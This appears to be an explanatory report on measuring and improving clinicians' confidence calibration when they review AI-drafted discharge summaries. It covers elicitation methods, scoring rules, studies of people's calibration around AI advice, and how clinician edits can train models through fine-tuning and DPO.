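The four-step question asks the doctor for a range first. In *Classical Meets Modern in the IDEA Protocol*, Hanea and Hemming word the first step as "Realistically, what do you think is the lowest plausible value?" The doctor then gives the highest plausible value, her best estimate, and her confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. The usual three-question version sets the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for a range she is 80% sure contains the true value.

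*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested the four steps in three studies. In these, 45 epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. After the experts' ranges were adjusted to a common confidence level of 80%, they contained the true value 68.1% of the time. The experts were still overconfident by about 12 percentage points, but less so than in earlier research. Two of the studies directly compared the four-step format with a three-step one, and four steps reduced overconfidence more (Cohen's d of 0.61). The confidence interval for that effect is 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be very small.

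Because people choose their own confidence levels, somebody has to put the ranges on a common scale before comparing them. Hemming and colleagues stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion:

new bound = best estimate ± distance to the old bound × (80 / stated confidence)

If the doctor answers 6 to 15 days, with a best estimate of 9 and 60% confidence, converting her answer to an 80% range increases the distance from 9 to each end by a third. The new range is 5 to 17 days. It includes the AI's prediction of 5, so her correction is less firm than "9 instead of 5" would suggest.

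The stretching is crude and can produce impossible values. With a stated confidence of only 20%, the lower bound would be minus three days. Hemming and colleagues cut off such values and let people revise an adjusted range that didn't reflect their views. The four answers also don't define a full probability distribution, because the method doesn't specify whether the best estimate is a mean, a median or the most likely value.

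Experts can easily game a calibration score that only counts how many of their ranges contain the truth. An expert asked for ten 80% ranges could give eight absurdly wide ones and two absurdly narrow ones and appear perfectly calibrated. Hemming and colleagues therefore also measured the width of the ranges, but they acknowledge that nobody has established whether their scores are proper, meaning that experts get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe.

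The interval score is a proper scoring rule, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range with a 10% chance of a miss on each side, it equals the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the truth falls outside it. If a patient stays 19 days, a range of 5 to 17 days scores 12 + 10 × 2 = 32.

### Quartiles and roulette

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) produces a whole probability distribution. O'Hagan, who developed it with Jeremy Oakley, describes the steps for an individual expert:

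1. She gives a lower and an upper limit, beyond which a value would greatly surprise her. The facilitator who runs the session asks her to imagine a report of a value just outside them. If she would believe it, the range is too narrow.
2. She gives her median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below.
3. She splits each half again, so that the two quartiles and the median divide the possibilities into four equally likely parts.
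4. The facilitator challenges the answers, she revises them if necessary, and software fits a curve to them.

For the hospital stay, the doctor might choose limits of 3 and 40 days, a median of 9 and quartiles of 7 and 13. She is then claiming that a stay of 7 to 9 days is as likely as a stay of more than 13 days. If that seems wrong to her, she can move the quartiles.

SHELF uses quartiles because people are bad at judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked people on one course how long a taxi ride to Heathrow might take. The average answer was about 90 minutes whether he first asked for a limit they were 95% sure of or one they were "almost sure" of. The group was small, but the result suggests that many people may take "95%" to mean little more than "very likely".

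In the roulette method, which SHELF also allows, the expert divides the range of possible values into about ten bins and distributes counters among them. Putting three counters in one bin and one in the next means the expert considers the first three times as likely. In *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs*, vets placed 20 five-pence coins, each worth 5% of the probability, on a laminated sheet.

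Experts find the roulette method easy to understand, but SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or thirds instead, because people may spread the counters too evenly or arrange them into a nice shape without thinking about the probabilities. However, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) reports that a similar method, in which people gave every interval a probability, did better than asking for a 90% range, whatever the width of the intervals. People who used it first also considered a broader range of values when they were later asked for a range in the usual way.

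Both methods take effort. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, seven experts tried a histogram, which works much like the roulette method, and a hybrid method. For the hybrid, they gave a lowest, highest and most likely value, then divided the probability among four sections of the range. Five experts preferred the hybrid. One expert couldn't complete the task and objected that 20 crosses were too few to make a histogram.

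Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *EXPLICIT*, timed 15 British general practitioners as they used the hybrid method in a spreadsheet. The sessions took about ten and a half minutes face to face and thirteen and a half by email, and roughly half of that was training. The questionnaire, which had some background questions and two estimates, took about five to six and a half minutes. The doctors who worked by email needed three to eleven reminders over six weeks. The four-step question requires less and is probably quicker, but a doctor would still have to think about both ends of the range.

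No one knows whether SHELF reduces overconfidence more than rival methods do. O'Hagan explains that a proper test would need to assign many real experts at random to different methods and ask them questions in their own field whose answers later become known.

### Asking a group

When a case is important enough for several experts, they can answer separately, compare notes and answer again. The IDEA protocol has four stages:

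1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question and answers it privately, usually in the four-step format.
2. **Discuss.** The experts see one another's anonymous answers. A facilitator helps them find misunderstandings and exchange evidence, but they don't have to agree.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second private answer.
4. **Aggregate.** The facilitator combines the second answers mathematically, often as a simple average.

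For a yes/no claim, the expert needs to give only the lowest plausible probability, the highest and a best estimate. Hanea and Hemming use only the best estimate for calibration and explain that the bounds are meant to improve that estimate.

In the reef study, 58 of the 76 participants completed both rounds, in eight groups of five to nine. The typical group's 80% ranges contained the truth 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second. Only 13 of the questions could be checked, so this gain amounts to one more correct range. The study also had no control group, so people might have improved just as much by reconsidering their answers alone.

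Combining answers had a clearer benefit. Even before the discussion, the groups' best estimates were more accurate than the typical individual's. Averaging all 58 people's estimates was no more accurate than averaging those of one small group, so a hospital wouldn't need a large panel.

The process took five weeks by email. Hemming and colleagues think a two-day workshop could replace it. SHELF needs a meeting too, but its experts finish by agreeing on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them. In O'Hagan's example, five experts spent a day producing three distributions about long-term illness in Britain, and training and preparation took the morning.

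### Matching the method to the time available

A doctor who spends 20 seconds on a draft can't spend five minutes describing her uncertainty about it. For routine review, the realistic choices are a single percentage for a fixed claim, a few buttons labelled with ranges, or yes/no/unsure with a stated threshold. Even these could be limited to high-risk items such as doses. The bags of coloured balls, the quartiles and the explanation of scoring belong in training.

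The four-step question suits an occasional numerical correction that will affect a decision, such as an expected length of stay when the hospital is short of beds. SHELF and IDEA make sense for a sample of difficult or costly cases, or for a value that will apply to many patients, such as the threshold at which software should send a draft to a second reviewer. A 20-minute discussion among five experts takes 100 minutes of their combined time, enough for 600 ten-second confidence ratings.

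Experts can also answer separately and have software average their answers. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024) suggest using a method of this kind from Britain's Medical Research Council for health decisions when time is short. They compared five protocols and found little or no empirical evidence for choosing between them, so they based their advice mainly on practicality.

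A hospital that collects careful judgements only on hard cases will learn little about confidence in routine ones. Adding some randomly chosen drafts solves this. Experts should also answer before they see a colleague's view, because it could anchor them as easily as a number on the screen.

### What if nobody knows the right answer?

Many corrections can never be proved right or wrong. For example, no later test will settle a disagreement between two specialists about whether a summary gives too much weight to a minor finding.

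A panel can supply a reference answer, ideally without seeing the first doctor's verdict or confidence. The doctor's score then measures how well she predicts the panel, including its mistakes. When the reference is itself uncertain, such as a later report that says "maybe", Wang and colleagues use the probability that the word means at least a 50% chance, rather than forcing a yes or no. With their illustrative curve for "maybe", the case counts as half true.

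Experts can also be tested on similar questions with known answers. When combining a group's judgments, Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on such questions. O'Hagan cites analyses in which this beat equal weighting, though the researchers had to judge it on other questions with known answers. The method assumes that experts who are reliable on the test questions will also be reliable on the real ones. Experts who review AI drafts could be tested with planted errors.

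Peer-based scoring uses colleagues' answers in place of the truth. In the simplest version, the doctor states the probability that a line is wrong, and the software calculates her Brier score from a colleague's verdict. But this rewards her for predicting the colleague's verdict. Suppose she is 90% sure that a dose is wrong. Suppose also that the colleague catches only a third of such errors, roughly the rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and never calls a correct dose wrong. The colleague will then call this dose wrong with probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so the doctor gets her best expected score by reporting 30%.

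A project can correct for this if it knows how often colleagues make mistakes. Let s be the share of real errors that the colleague catches and f the share of correct lines that the colleague wrongly rejects. If the doctor believes that the line is wrong with probability p, the probability q that the colleague will reject it is:

q = ps + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The software could ask the doctor to predict her colleague's verdict, score that prediction, and use the second formula to recover her own belief. With q = 0.3, s = 1/3 and f = 0, the formula gives 90%. This works only if s and f are known, differ from each other and apply to the case. It also assumes that the doctor and her colleague don't share a source of error. If both rely on the same wrong weight in the chart, they will agree and both score well.

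A more elaborate method, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each expert for her own answer and for the share of colleagues who will give each answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts expect 10% of their colleagues to call a line wrong and 25% do, those 25% gain points. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each expert should expect her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. The theory requires many respondents who start from the same background beliefs, which rules the method out for a draft that only one or two doctors review.

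Peer-based scores also don't distinguish honest agreement from shared carelessness. If every doctor approves every draft without reading it, their answers match perfectly. Planting errors in some drafts would expose the carelessness.

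## How well calibrated are professionals, and what improves their calibration?

A hospital can measure a doctor's calibration once someone has checked enough of her corrections. If a pharmacist has checked 200 of them, for example, the hospital can group them by the confidence the doctor stated and calculate the share of each group that was right.

| Stated confidence | Corrections | Upheld | Share upheld | Gap |
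|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points underconfident |
| 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0 |
| 95% | 100 | 83 | 83% | 12 points overconfident |

The average gap, weighted by the number of corrections in each row, is (40 × 10 + 60 × 0 + 100 × 12) / 200 = 8 percentage points. This is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, define in general as:

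ECE = sum over all groups of (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here n is the number of judgements in a group and N is the total. Comparing only the overall averages would make this doctor look better calibrated, because her underconfidence in the first row offsets some of her overconfidence in the last. Her average confidence is 83.5% and the pharmacist upheld 79.5% of her corrections, a difference of 4 percentage points.

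Small samples can show a gap between confidence and accuracy by chance. A doctor who says 80% and is right 80% of the time in the long run will still be about 10 points off, on average, over ten corrections. In the table, the gap in the first row could easily be luck, but the one in the last row is too large for that. The pharmacist should also check a random selection of corrections. If he checks only those that a colleague has questioned, the doctor will seem more overconfident than she is.

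### Calibrated but uninformative

Perfectly calibrated answers can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 lines in a batch of AI drafts are wrong. One doctor knows this rate and gives every line a 10% chance of being wrong. Her ECE is zero, but her answers don't help anyone decide which lines to check. A second doctor gives 100 lines an 82% chance of being wrong and the other 900 a 2% chance. If 82 lines in the first group and 18 in the second turn out to be wrong, her ECE is also zero, but reviewers can find 82 of the 100 errors by checking only the first group.

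The Brier score tells these doctors apart because it combines calibration with resolution, the ability to separate cases that turn out differently:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

The calibration error here is the average squared gap. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's error rate and the overall rate. The last term is the overall rate times one minus that rate, or 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and is the same for both doctors. The first doctor has a resolution of zero and scores 0.09. The second has a resolution of 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.058, which improves her score to 0.032.

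### Doctors, lawyers and weather forecasters

Doctors' confidence often changes little when a case gets harder. In one US experiment, 118 general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two difficult, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier diagnoses right and 5.8% of the difficult ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4. If those ratings are read as percentages, the doctors were 17 points too confident on the easier cases and 58 points too confident on the difficult ones. More confident doctors also asked for fewer additional tests.

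The 58-point gap probably overstates doctors' overconfidence in everyday practice. A doctor who rates their confidence at 6.4 out of 10 doesn't necessarily expect to be right 64% of the time. Overconfidence is also almost inevitable on cases that nearly everyone gets wrong, since doctors can't tell that the cases were chosen for their difficulty. But the experiment suggests that a doctor's confidence is a poor guide to which cases need a second look.

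A similar pattern appears in dentistry. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer*, dentists and dental students assessed seven cases. Their average confidence per case ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 out of 10, while accuracy ranged from 35% to 70%. They were slightly more confident on the case with the lowest accuracy than on one that 54% of them got right.

Some professionals are underconfident instead. In *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a European study of facial melanoma, accuracy did not seem to correspond to stated confidence. It corresponded somewhat better to the perceived difficulty of the case. Participants in three of the four experience groups, including the most experienced, said they were "not confident" about some easy lesions that they diagnosed correctly.

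Lawyers in one study were overconfident overall about their own cases, and those with more years of experience were no better calibrated. For *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 US attorneys to name the minimum outcome they would accept in a case heading for trial and to give the probability of achieving it, then compared these predictions with how the cases ended.

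Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) found that when US forecasters gave a certain probability of rain, it rained about that often.

Feedback is the usual explanation for why some professionals are better calibrated than others. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and makes hundreds of similar forecasts a year. A lawyer may wait years for a verdict, and each case is different. Clinicians rarely hear that a diagnosis was wrong, and often take silence to mean that they were right, according to *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023). Likewise, when a doctor corrects a dose in a discharge summary, the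 patient goes home and nobody tells the doctor whether the original dose was wrong.

However, these jobs differ in more than feedback. Forecasters know how often it rains in their region at a given time of year, so they have a sensible starting point. They also have no client who wants a particular forecast, whereas a lawyer is paid to pursue the outcome she is predicting. Comparing professions can't show how much each difference matters, but an experiment can test the effect of feedback directly.

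### What does feedback improve?

Staal and colleagues recruited 125 Dutch medical interns, of whom 116 finished the experiment. Each diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, choosing from five possible answers. One group got no feedback, a second learned whether each answer was right, and a third also saw the correct diagnosis with an explanation of how to recognise it. All three groups then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback.

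| Feedback in the first phase | Accuracy in the test | Average confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 5.7 |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 6.4 |
| Correct answer and explanation | 68% | 6.4 |

The interns were about 8 points overconfident without feedback and slightly underconfident with either kind. Their average confidence rose with feedback, but their accuracy rose more, so the overconfidence disappeared mainly because they had become better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better at judging their own accuracy.

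Their main measure of calibration, R², has a similar limitation. R² is the share of the variation in interns' accuracy that goes with variation in their confidence. It doesn't measure the gap between confidence and accuracy, so a group in which everyone was exactly 30 points too confident could still score a perfect 1. Interns' R² rose from 0.05 without feedback to 0.12 with simple feedback and 0.19 with explanations. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* reports an R² of 0.03 for internal medicine residents, so residents' confidence was almost no help in predicting which of them were more accurate.

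Feedback did not help on the difficult X-rays, where R² stayed at 0.01 or 0.02 in all three groups. This is weak evidence, because only two of the test cases were difficult. A plausible explanation is that people need the same knowledge to judge their confidence as to make the diagnosis, as the dermatology study *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* suggests. For example, a doctor who has never heard of an interaction between two drugs has no reason to doubt a dose that should have been adjusted for it. The study also cites a review by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who found that warnings, rewards and clear instructions did little to reduce overconfidence.

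Ma and colleagues compared three ways to improve calibration. They asked 241 online workers to predict from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and to state their confidence. No AI was involved at this stage. Besides a control group, there were three conditions:

- **Feedback.** People first made 20 practice predictions. After each, they saw the right answer and whether they had been over- or underconfident. At the end, a chart compared their confidence with their accuracy.
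- **Thinking the opposite.** Before stating their confidence, people said which details favoured the other answer and why they might be wrong.
- **Betting.** People could stake up to ten coins on each prediction, at 200 coins to the dollar.

Feedback and thinking the opposite both reduced the ECE, but betting did not. Ma and colleagues suggest that people may not have minded losing a few coins worth half a cent each. Thinking the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. A similar exercise failed in the lawyers' study, where attorneys who listed reasons they might not reach their goal were no better calibrated than the rest. Perhaps the exercise helps online workers glancing at a profile more than lawyers who have already considered the weaknesses of a case over months of work.

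The control group's confidence was the least accurate, but people in that group rated their confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and thinking-the-opposite groups rated theirs. A hospital therefore can't find out who needs training by asking staff whether their confidence is appropriate. As with the interns, all three methods also made answers more accurate, and the feedback group had seen 20 extra examples with answers, so the workers may have learned as much about incomes as about how far to trust their own judgment.

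### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers, called seed questions, but it doesn't change the experts' calibration. For each seed question, an expert gives three values: a low value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that she thinks the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is well calibrated, the truth will fall below her low value 5% of the time, between her low value and her median 45% of the time, and so on.

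With 20 seed questions, the ideal counts in the four ranges are 1, 9, 9 and 1. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert's counts would differ at least this much from the ideal by chance. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores 0.62, while one whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, scores 0.006. The method weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how informative their ranges are, so very wide ranges reduce an expert's weight. It can also exclude experts who score below a threshold. The first expert will have about a hundred times as much weight as the second, unless the second's ranges are far more informative.

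Such steep weights can depend on very few answers. With one more miss at each end, the first expert would have counts of 3, 7, 7 and 3, and her score would fall from 0.62 to 0.10.

Researchers disagree about how well Cooke's method works on new questions. Testing the weights on the seed questions that produced them favours the method. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and tested them on the removed question. He found no statistically significant advantage over simply averaging the experts. Cooke replied that this test is unfair to his method. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her score, which gives her more weight when the weights are tested on that question.

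Colson and Cooke (2017) split the seed questions from 33 professional studies into training and test sets, in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. When the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them, weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in all but one study. On the held-out questions, performance weights still did better in most studies, but by less. This is reasonable evidence that the weights carry over to similar questions, though not necessarily to the ones the experts were hired to answer.

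If planted errors serve as the seed questions, the scoring has to change, because Cooke's method scores estimates of quantities and a doctor would give the probability that each line is wrong. A hospital with only 20 planted errors per doctor would do better to use the results to adjust each doctor's weight slightly than to ignore some doctors altogether.

### Adjusting confidence after collection

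A hospital can also correct the stated numbers. Using the table at the start of this section, it could store the doctor's "95%" as 83%. It should hesitate to turn her "60%" into 70%, since 40 corrections are too few to be sure. For a new doctor, it could start with the average adjustment for her colleagues and rely more on her own record as it grew. These adjustments need updating when the AI changes, because a new model will make different mistakes. They also can't add resolution, so if a doctor says 10% for every line, the adjusted figure will still be the same for every line.

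All this requires known outcomes. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses agreement between annotators instead. Each annotator labels a text and states a confidence c, and the software adjusts c in two steps.

The first step depends on the number of possible labels, C, and treats them all as equally likely beforehand:

p = c / (c + (1 − c)(C − 1))

The second step uses the annotator's record. Let s be how often she gives a label when at least one colleague gave it to the same text, and f how often she gives it when no colleague did. The new confidence is:

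p′ = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a reviewer sorts errors into four categories and is 80% sure that a particular error is "wrong dose". The first step reduces this to 57%. If her colleagues usually agree with her (s = 0.9 and f = 0.2), the second step raises it to 86%. If they often don't (s = 0.6 and f = 0.4), the second step raises it only to 67%.

The first step is questionable because a reviewer who says she is 80% sure has presumably already allowed for there being four options, so the formula lowers her confidence a second time for the same reason. With ten categories, her 80% would become 31%. With only two, such as "right" and "wrong", the first step changes nothing, and the second raises her confidence whenever s is greater than f. The formula would therefore raise even an overconfident doctor's confidence if she agreed with her colleagues more often than chance, which would make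 it a poor choice for simple accept-or-reject decisions.

Wu and colleagues tested the method by training a text classifier on the adjusted labels. On 3,221 tweets about vaccines, with four categories, the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose from 74.5 to 75.2. On 1,480 fact-checks of COVID-19 disinformation, with ten categories, it fell from 71.1 to 70.4. The researchers attribute the drop to too little overlap between annotators, which made the annotators' reliability hard to estimate. The severe reduction for ten categories may also have contributed. Both differences are small, and results varied a lot between test runs.

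Wu and colleagues also warn that their method fails when poor annotators agree with each other. If most doctors on a ward believe that age alone justifies the lower dose of apixaban, they will confirm one another's unnecessary corrections. A pharmacist who keeps restoring 5 mg will look unreliable, though she is the only one applying the drug label correctly. The experiment couldn't detect this problem, because most of its test examples were texts on which confident annotators had agreed.

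### Do people copy the AI's confidence?

Many AI systems display a confidence level, and people's own confidence can shift towards it. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 online workers each make 120 income predictions, 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its stated confidence also averaged 80%. The workers were right 64% of the time on their own.

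In the second stage, people stated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer to each question. Their average confidence still moved towards the AI's (Cohen's d of 0.42), and it stayed closer in the third stage, without the AI (0.30). It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, competed with them to give the final answer, or made every decision itself while they watched.

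This worsened most people's calibration. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took their confidence further above their accuracy. More accurate people had been slightly more confident before they worked with the AI (a correlation of 0.17), but afterwards there was no detectable relationship.

Some of the change in confidence may have had causes other than the AI. Everyone used the AI in the second stage, so the experiment can't show how confidence would have changed without it, and people often become more confident with practice. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above 80% became less confident, which practice wouldn't explain. But unusually high averages also tend to fall when people are measured again.

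Telling people whether each answer was right weakened the effect. Their confidence in the third stage was then no longer significantly closer to the AI's than at the start. A hospital that shows doctors an AI's confidence but doesn't tell them how their own decisions turned out would reproduce the less favourable condition, the one without feedback.

Explanations can also raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the AI's answer, while their confidence hardly changed. Then seeing an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, describes one study that found the same result among clinicians.

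A rise in confidence is sometimes justified. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students' confidence rose from 5.2 to 7 out of 10 after they used a language model. They also had the right diagnosis among their top five in 91% of cases, compared with 47% for students without the model. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists and an AI model could each see the other side's assessment, and this support made confidence more informative. Their high-confidence answers were 16 percentage points more accurate than their low-confidence ones without the support and 33 points more accurate with it.

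*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that more confident participants gave more complete answers if they had declined AI advice, but that confidence and completeness were unrelated among those who relied on it. Participants chose whether to use the advice, so those who relied on it may have been worse judges of their own work from the start.

### Calibrating people before they use AI

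Better-calibrated experts may also make better use of AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), AI raised radiologists' accuracy by about half a percentage point on average. Among radiologists who were equally accurate on their own, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained about half a point more. A radiologist who knows when she is likely to be wrong can use the AI's advice only in those cases. The study didn't test this explanation by changing anyone's calibration.

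In their last experiment, Ma and colleagues gave half of 117 online workers the feedback session before they predicted incomes with an AI that was right 75% of the time. When the trained workers disagreed with the AI, they were more likely than the untrained to go with whichever side was more confident. They rejected less of the AI's correct advice, and their final accuracy was higher than both the untrained group's and the AI's alone. However, they accepted wrong advice about as often as the untrained group did. Following the more confident side works only when the AI's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Where that confidence was misleading, the trained workers made more mistakes than the untrained.

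The benefit may again have come largely from practice. Even before they saw the AI's advice, the trained people were right 78% of the time, more often than the AI.

### Before or after seeing the AI's answer?

An expert's stated confidence may already include the AI's judgment if she has seen its answer. Suppose a doctor and an AI independently assess a dose, starting from even odds that it is wrong, and each ends up 80% sure that it is. Each assessment alone gives odds of 4 to 1, so together they give 16 to 1, or 94%. A doctor who has seen the AI's answer might sensibly report 94% herself. If software then combines her figure with the AI's 80%, it counts the AI's judgment twice and gets 64 to 1, or 98%.

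In Li and colleagues' experiment, people with an AI adviser stated their confidence before and after seeing its answer. Their average confidence differed from the AI's by 7.9 points before and 3.0 points after. An answer that a doctor gives before seeing the AI's is therefore closer to an independent opinion, though not fully independent if the doctor has worked with the AI for a while.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 veterinary radiologists who saw an AI's results from the start with eight who recorded their own answers before seeing them. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw its results from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first. For findings on which experts usually agree, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong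 (66% versus 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% versus 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% versus 91%.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. They also found the AI less useful, although it was more accurate than they were. Committing to an answer seems to make people less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. All these differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

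In a more recent trial, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% initially and 82% after revising. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores was not statistically significant. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

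Who answered first also affected the AI. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. Some of the difference may come from the physicians' changed starting point, but Everett and colleagues think the model was influenced by what it had read. To get two independent opinions, the software has to hide each side's answer from the other.

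A blind first judgement can also take longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, it added 57 seconds to a case of about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first, but their times varied so much that a moderate delay could have gone undetected.

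Getting a doctor's blind judgment would take much longer for a discharge summary than for a diagnosis. She can diagnose a case before seeing the AI's diagnosis, but to judge a summary blind she would have to write one herself, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. She could instead answer a single item blind, such as the dose of apixaban, and state her confidence in her answer. If the software prompted her to do this on one draft in 20, chosen at random, and it took 90 seconds each time, it would add an average of less than five seconds per draft. The hospital could then compare her confidence on blind answers with her confidence on ordinary drafts to estimate how much seeing the AI's answers shifts it.

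## How do models learn from marks, edits and confidence ratings?

A developer has to turn a doctor's correction into an example or a score before training a model on it. Suppose she changes "apixaban 5 mg" to "apixaban 2.5 mg" in a draft discharge summary. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that such an edit can be used to train a model in three ways. The model can learn to write the edited text, to prefer it to the draft, or to write drafts that need less editing.

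### One edit, three training signals

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the edited summary. The model will have only the chart when it writes the next summary, whereas the video models read the user's feedback in their prompts. The log-probability of a summary is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so in a 300-word summary "2.5" counts no more than any of the other 299 words, some of which may belong to errors that the doctor missed.

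Training the model to need less editing requires a measure of how much the doctor changed. Misra and colleagues count the words the user inserted, deleted or replaced, and divide by the length of the draft. Correcting the dose replaces one word in 300, for a score of 0.003, while turning a paragraph into a list could easily score thirty times as much. They analysed this kind of training mathematically but found it too hard to implement for their experiments.

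The third option is a preference pair. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on such pairs without building a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)] − β log [π(B | x) / π₀(B | x)] )

- x is the input, here the patient's chart. A is the summary after the doctor's edit, and B is the draft before it.
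- π(A | x) is the probability that the model in training would write A, given x.
- π₀(A | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a copy that training leaves unchanged. The ratio shows how much more likely A has become since training began.
- σ is the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

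Before training, both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the edited summary twice as likely and the draft half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1, but only to 0.63 with β = 0.1. With the smaller β, the model has to move much further from the reference for the same reduction. A pair has less influence on training once the model ranks it correctly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make a model's output degenerate.

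The reference model should normally be the one that wrote the drafts. If the developer doesn't have access to that model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning another model on the preferred texts and using it as the reference.

Fine-tuning would reinforce an error that the doctor missed, but under DPO the error has little effect because it appears in both summaries. The summaries are identical up to the dose, so those words affect both ratios equally and cancel out. The words after the dose cancel only approximately, because their probabilities depend on what came before. This difference could matter a lot if doctors miss about two-thirds of errors, as they did in the simulation with planted mistakes.

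### Why small corrections are hard to learn from

DPO works less well when the two texts in a pair are nearly identical. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) found that training sometimes broke down completely when the texts differed by one small rewrite. They got better results with a variant of DPO designed for similar texts.

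One likely cause is that the loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. In the example above, the loss would also fall to 0.22 if the edited summary became half as likely and the draft one-eighth as likely. The model would then be more likely to write 2.5 mg than 5 mg, but also more likely than before to write something else.

Developers may also discard such pairs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's team filtered out pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. This makes sense for general chat, where two similar answers are often equally good. But the two apixaban summaries differ by one word in 300, so the same filter could remove a correction that prevents serious bleeding.

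Fine-tuning on an edited summary mainly teaches the model to copy what it already does, because most of the summary is the model's own writing. Adding the fine-tuning and DPO losses together might help, because fine-tuning keeps the edited text likely and DPO emphasises the change.

Misra and colleagues tested this with simulated edits. One language model wrote emails and summaries, and another edited them as a user with hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting. The user applied every preference in the "full" condition and only some in the "partial" condition. They trained models on 10,000 emails or 20,000 summaries, then measured how heavily a user who applied every preference edited 200 new texts. The table gives the average number of word edits per word of draft, so lower is better.

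| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
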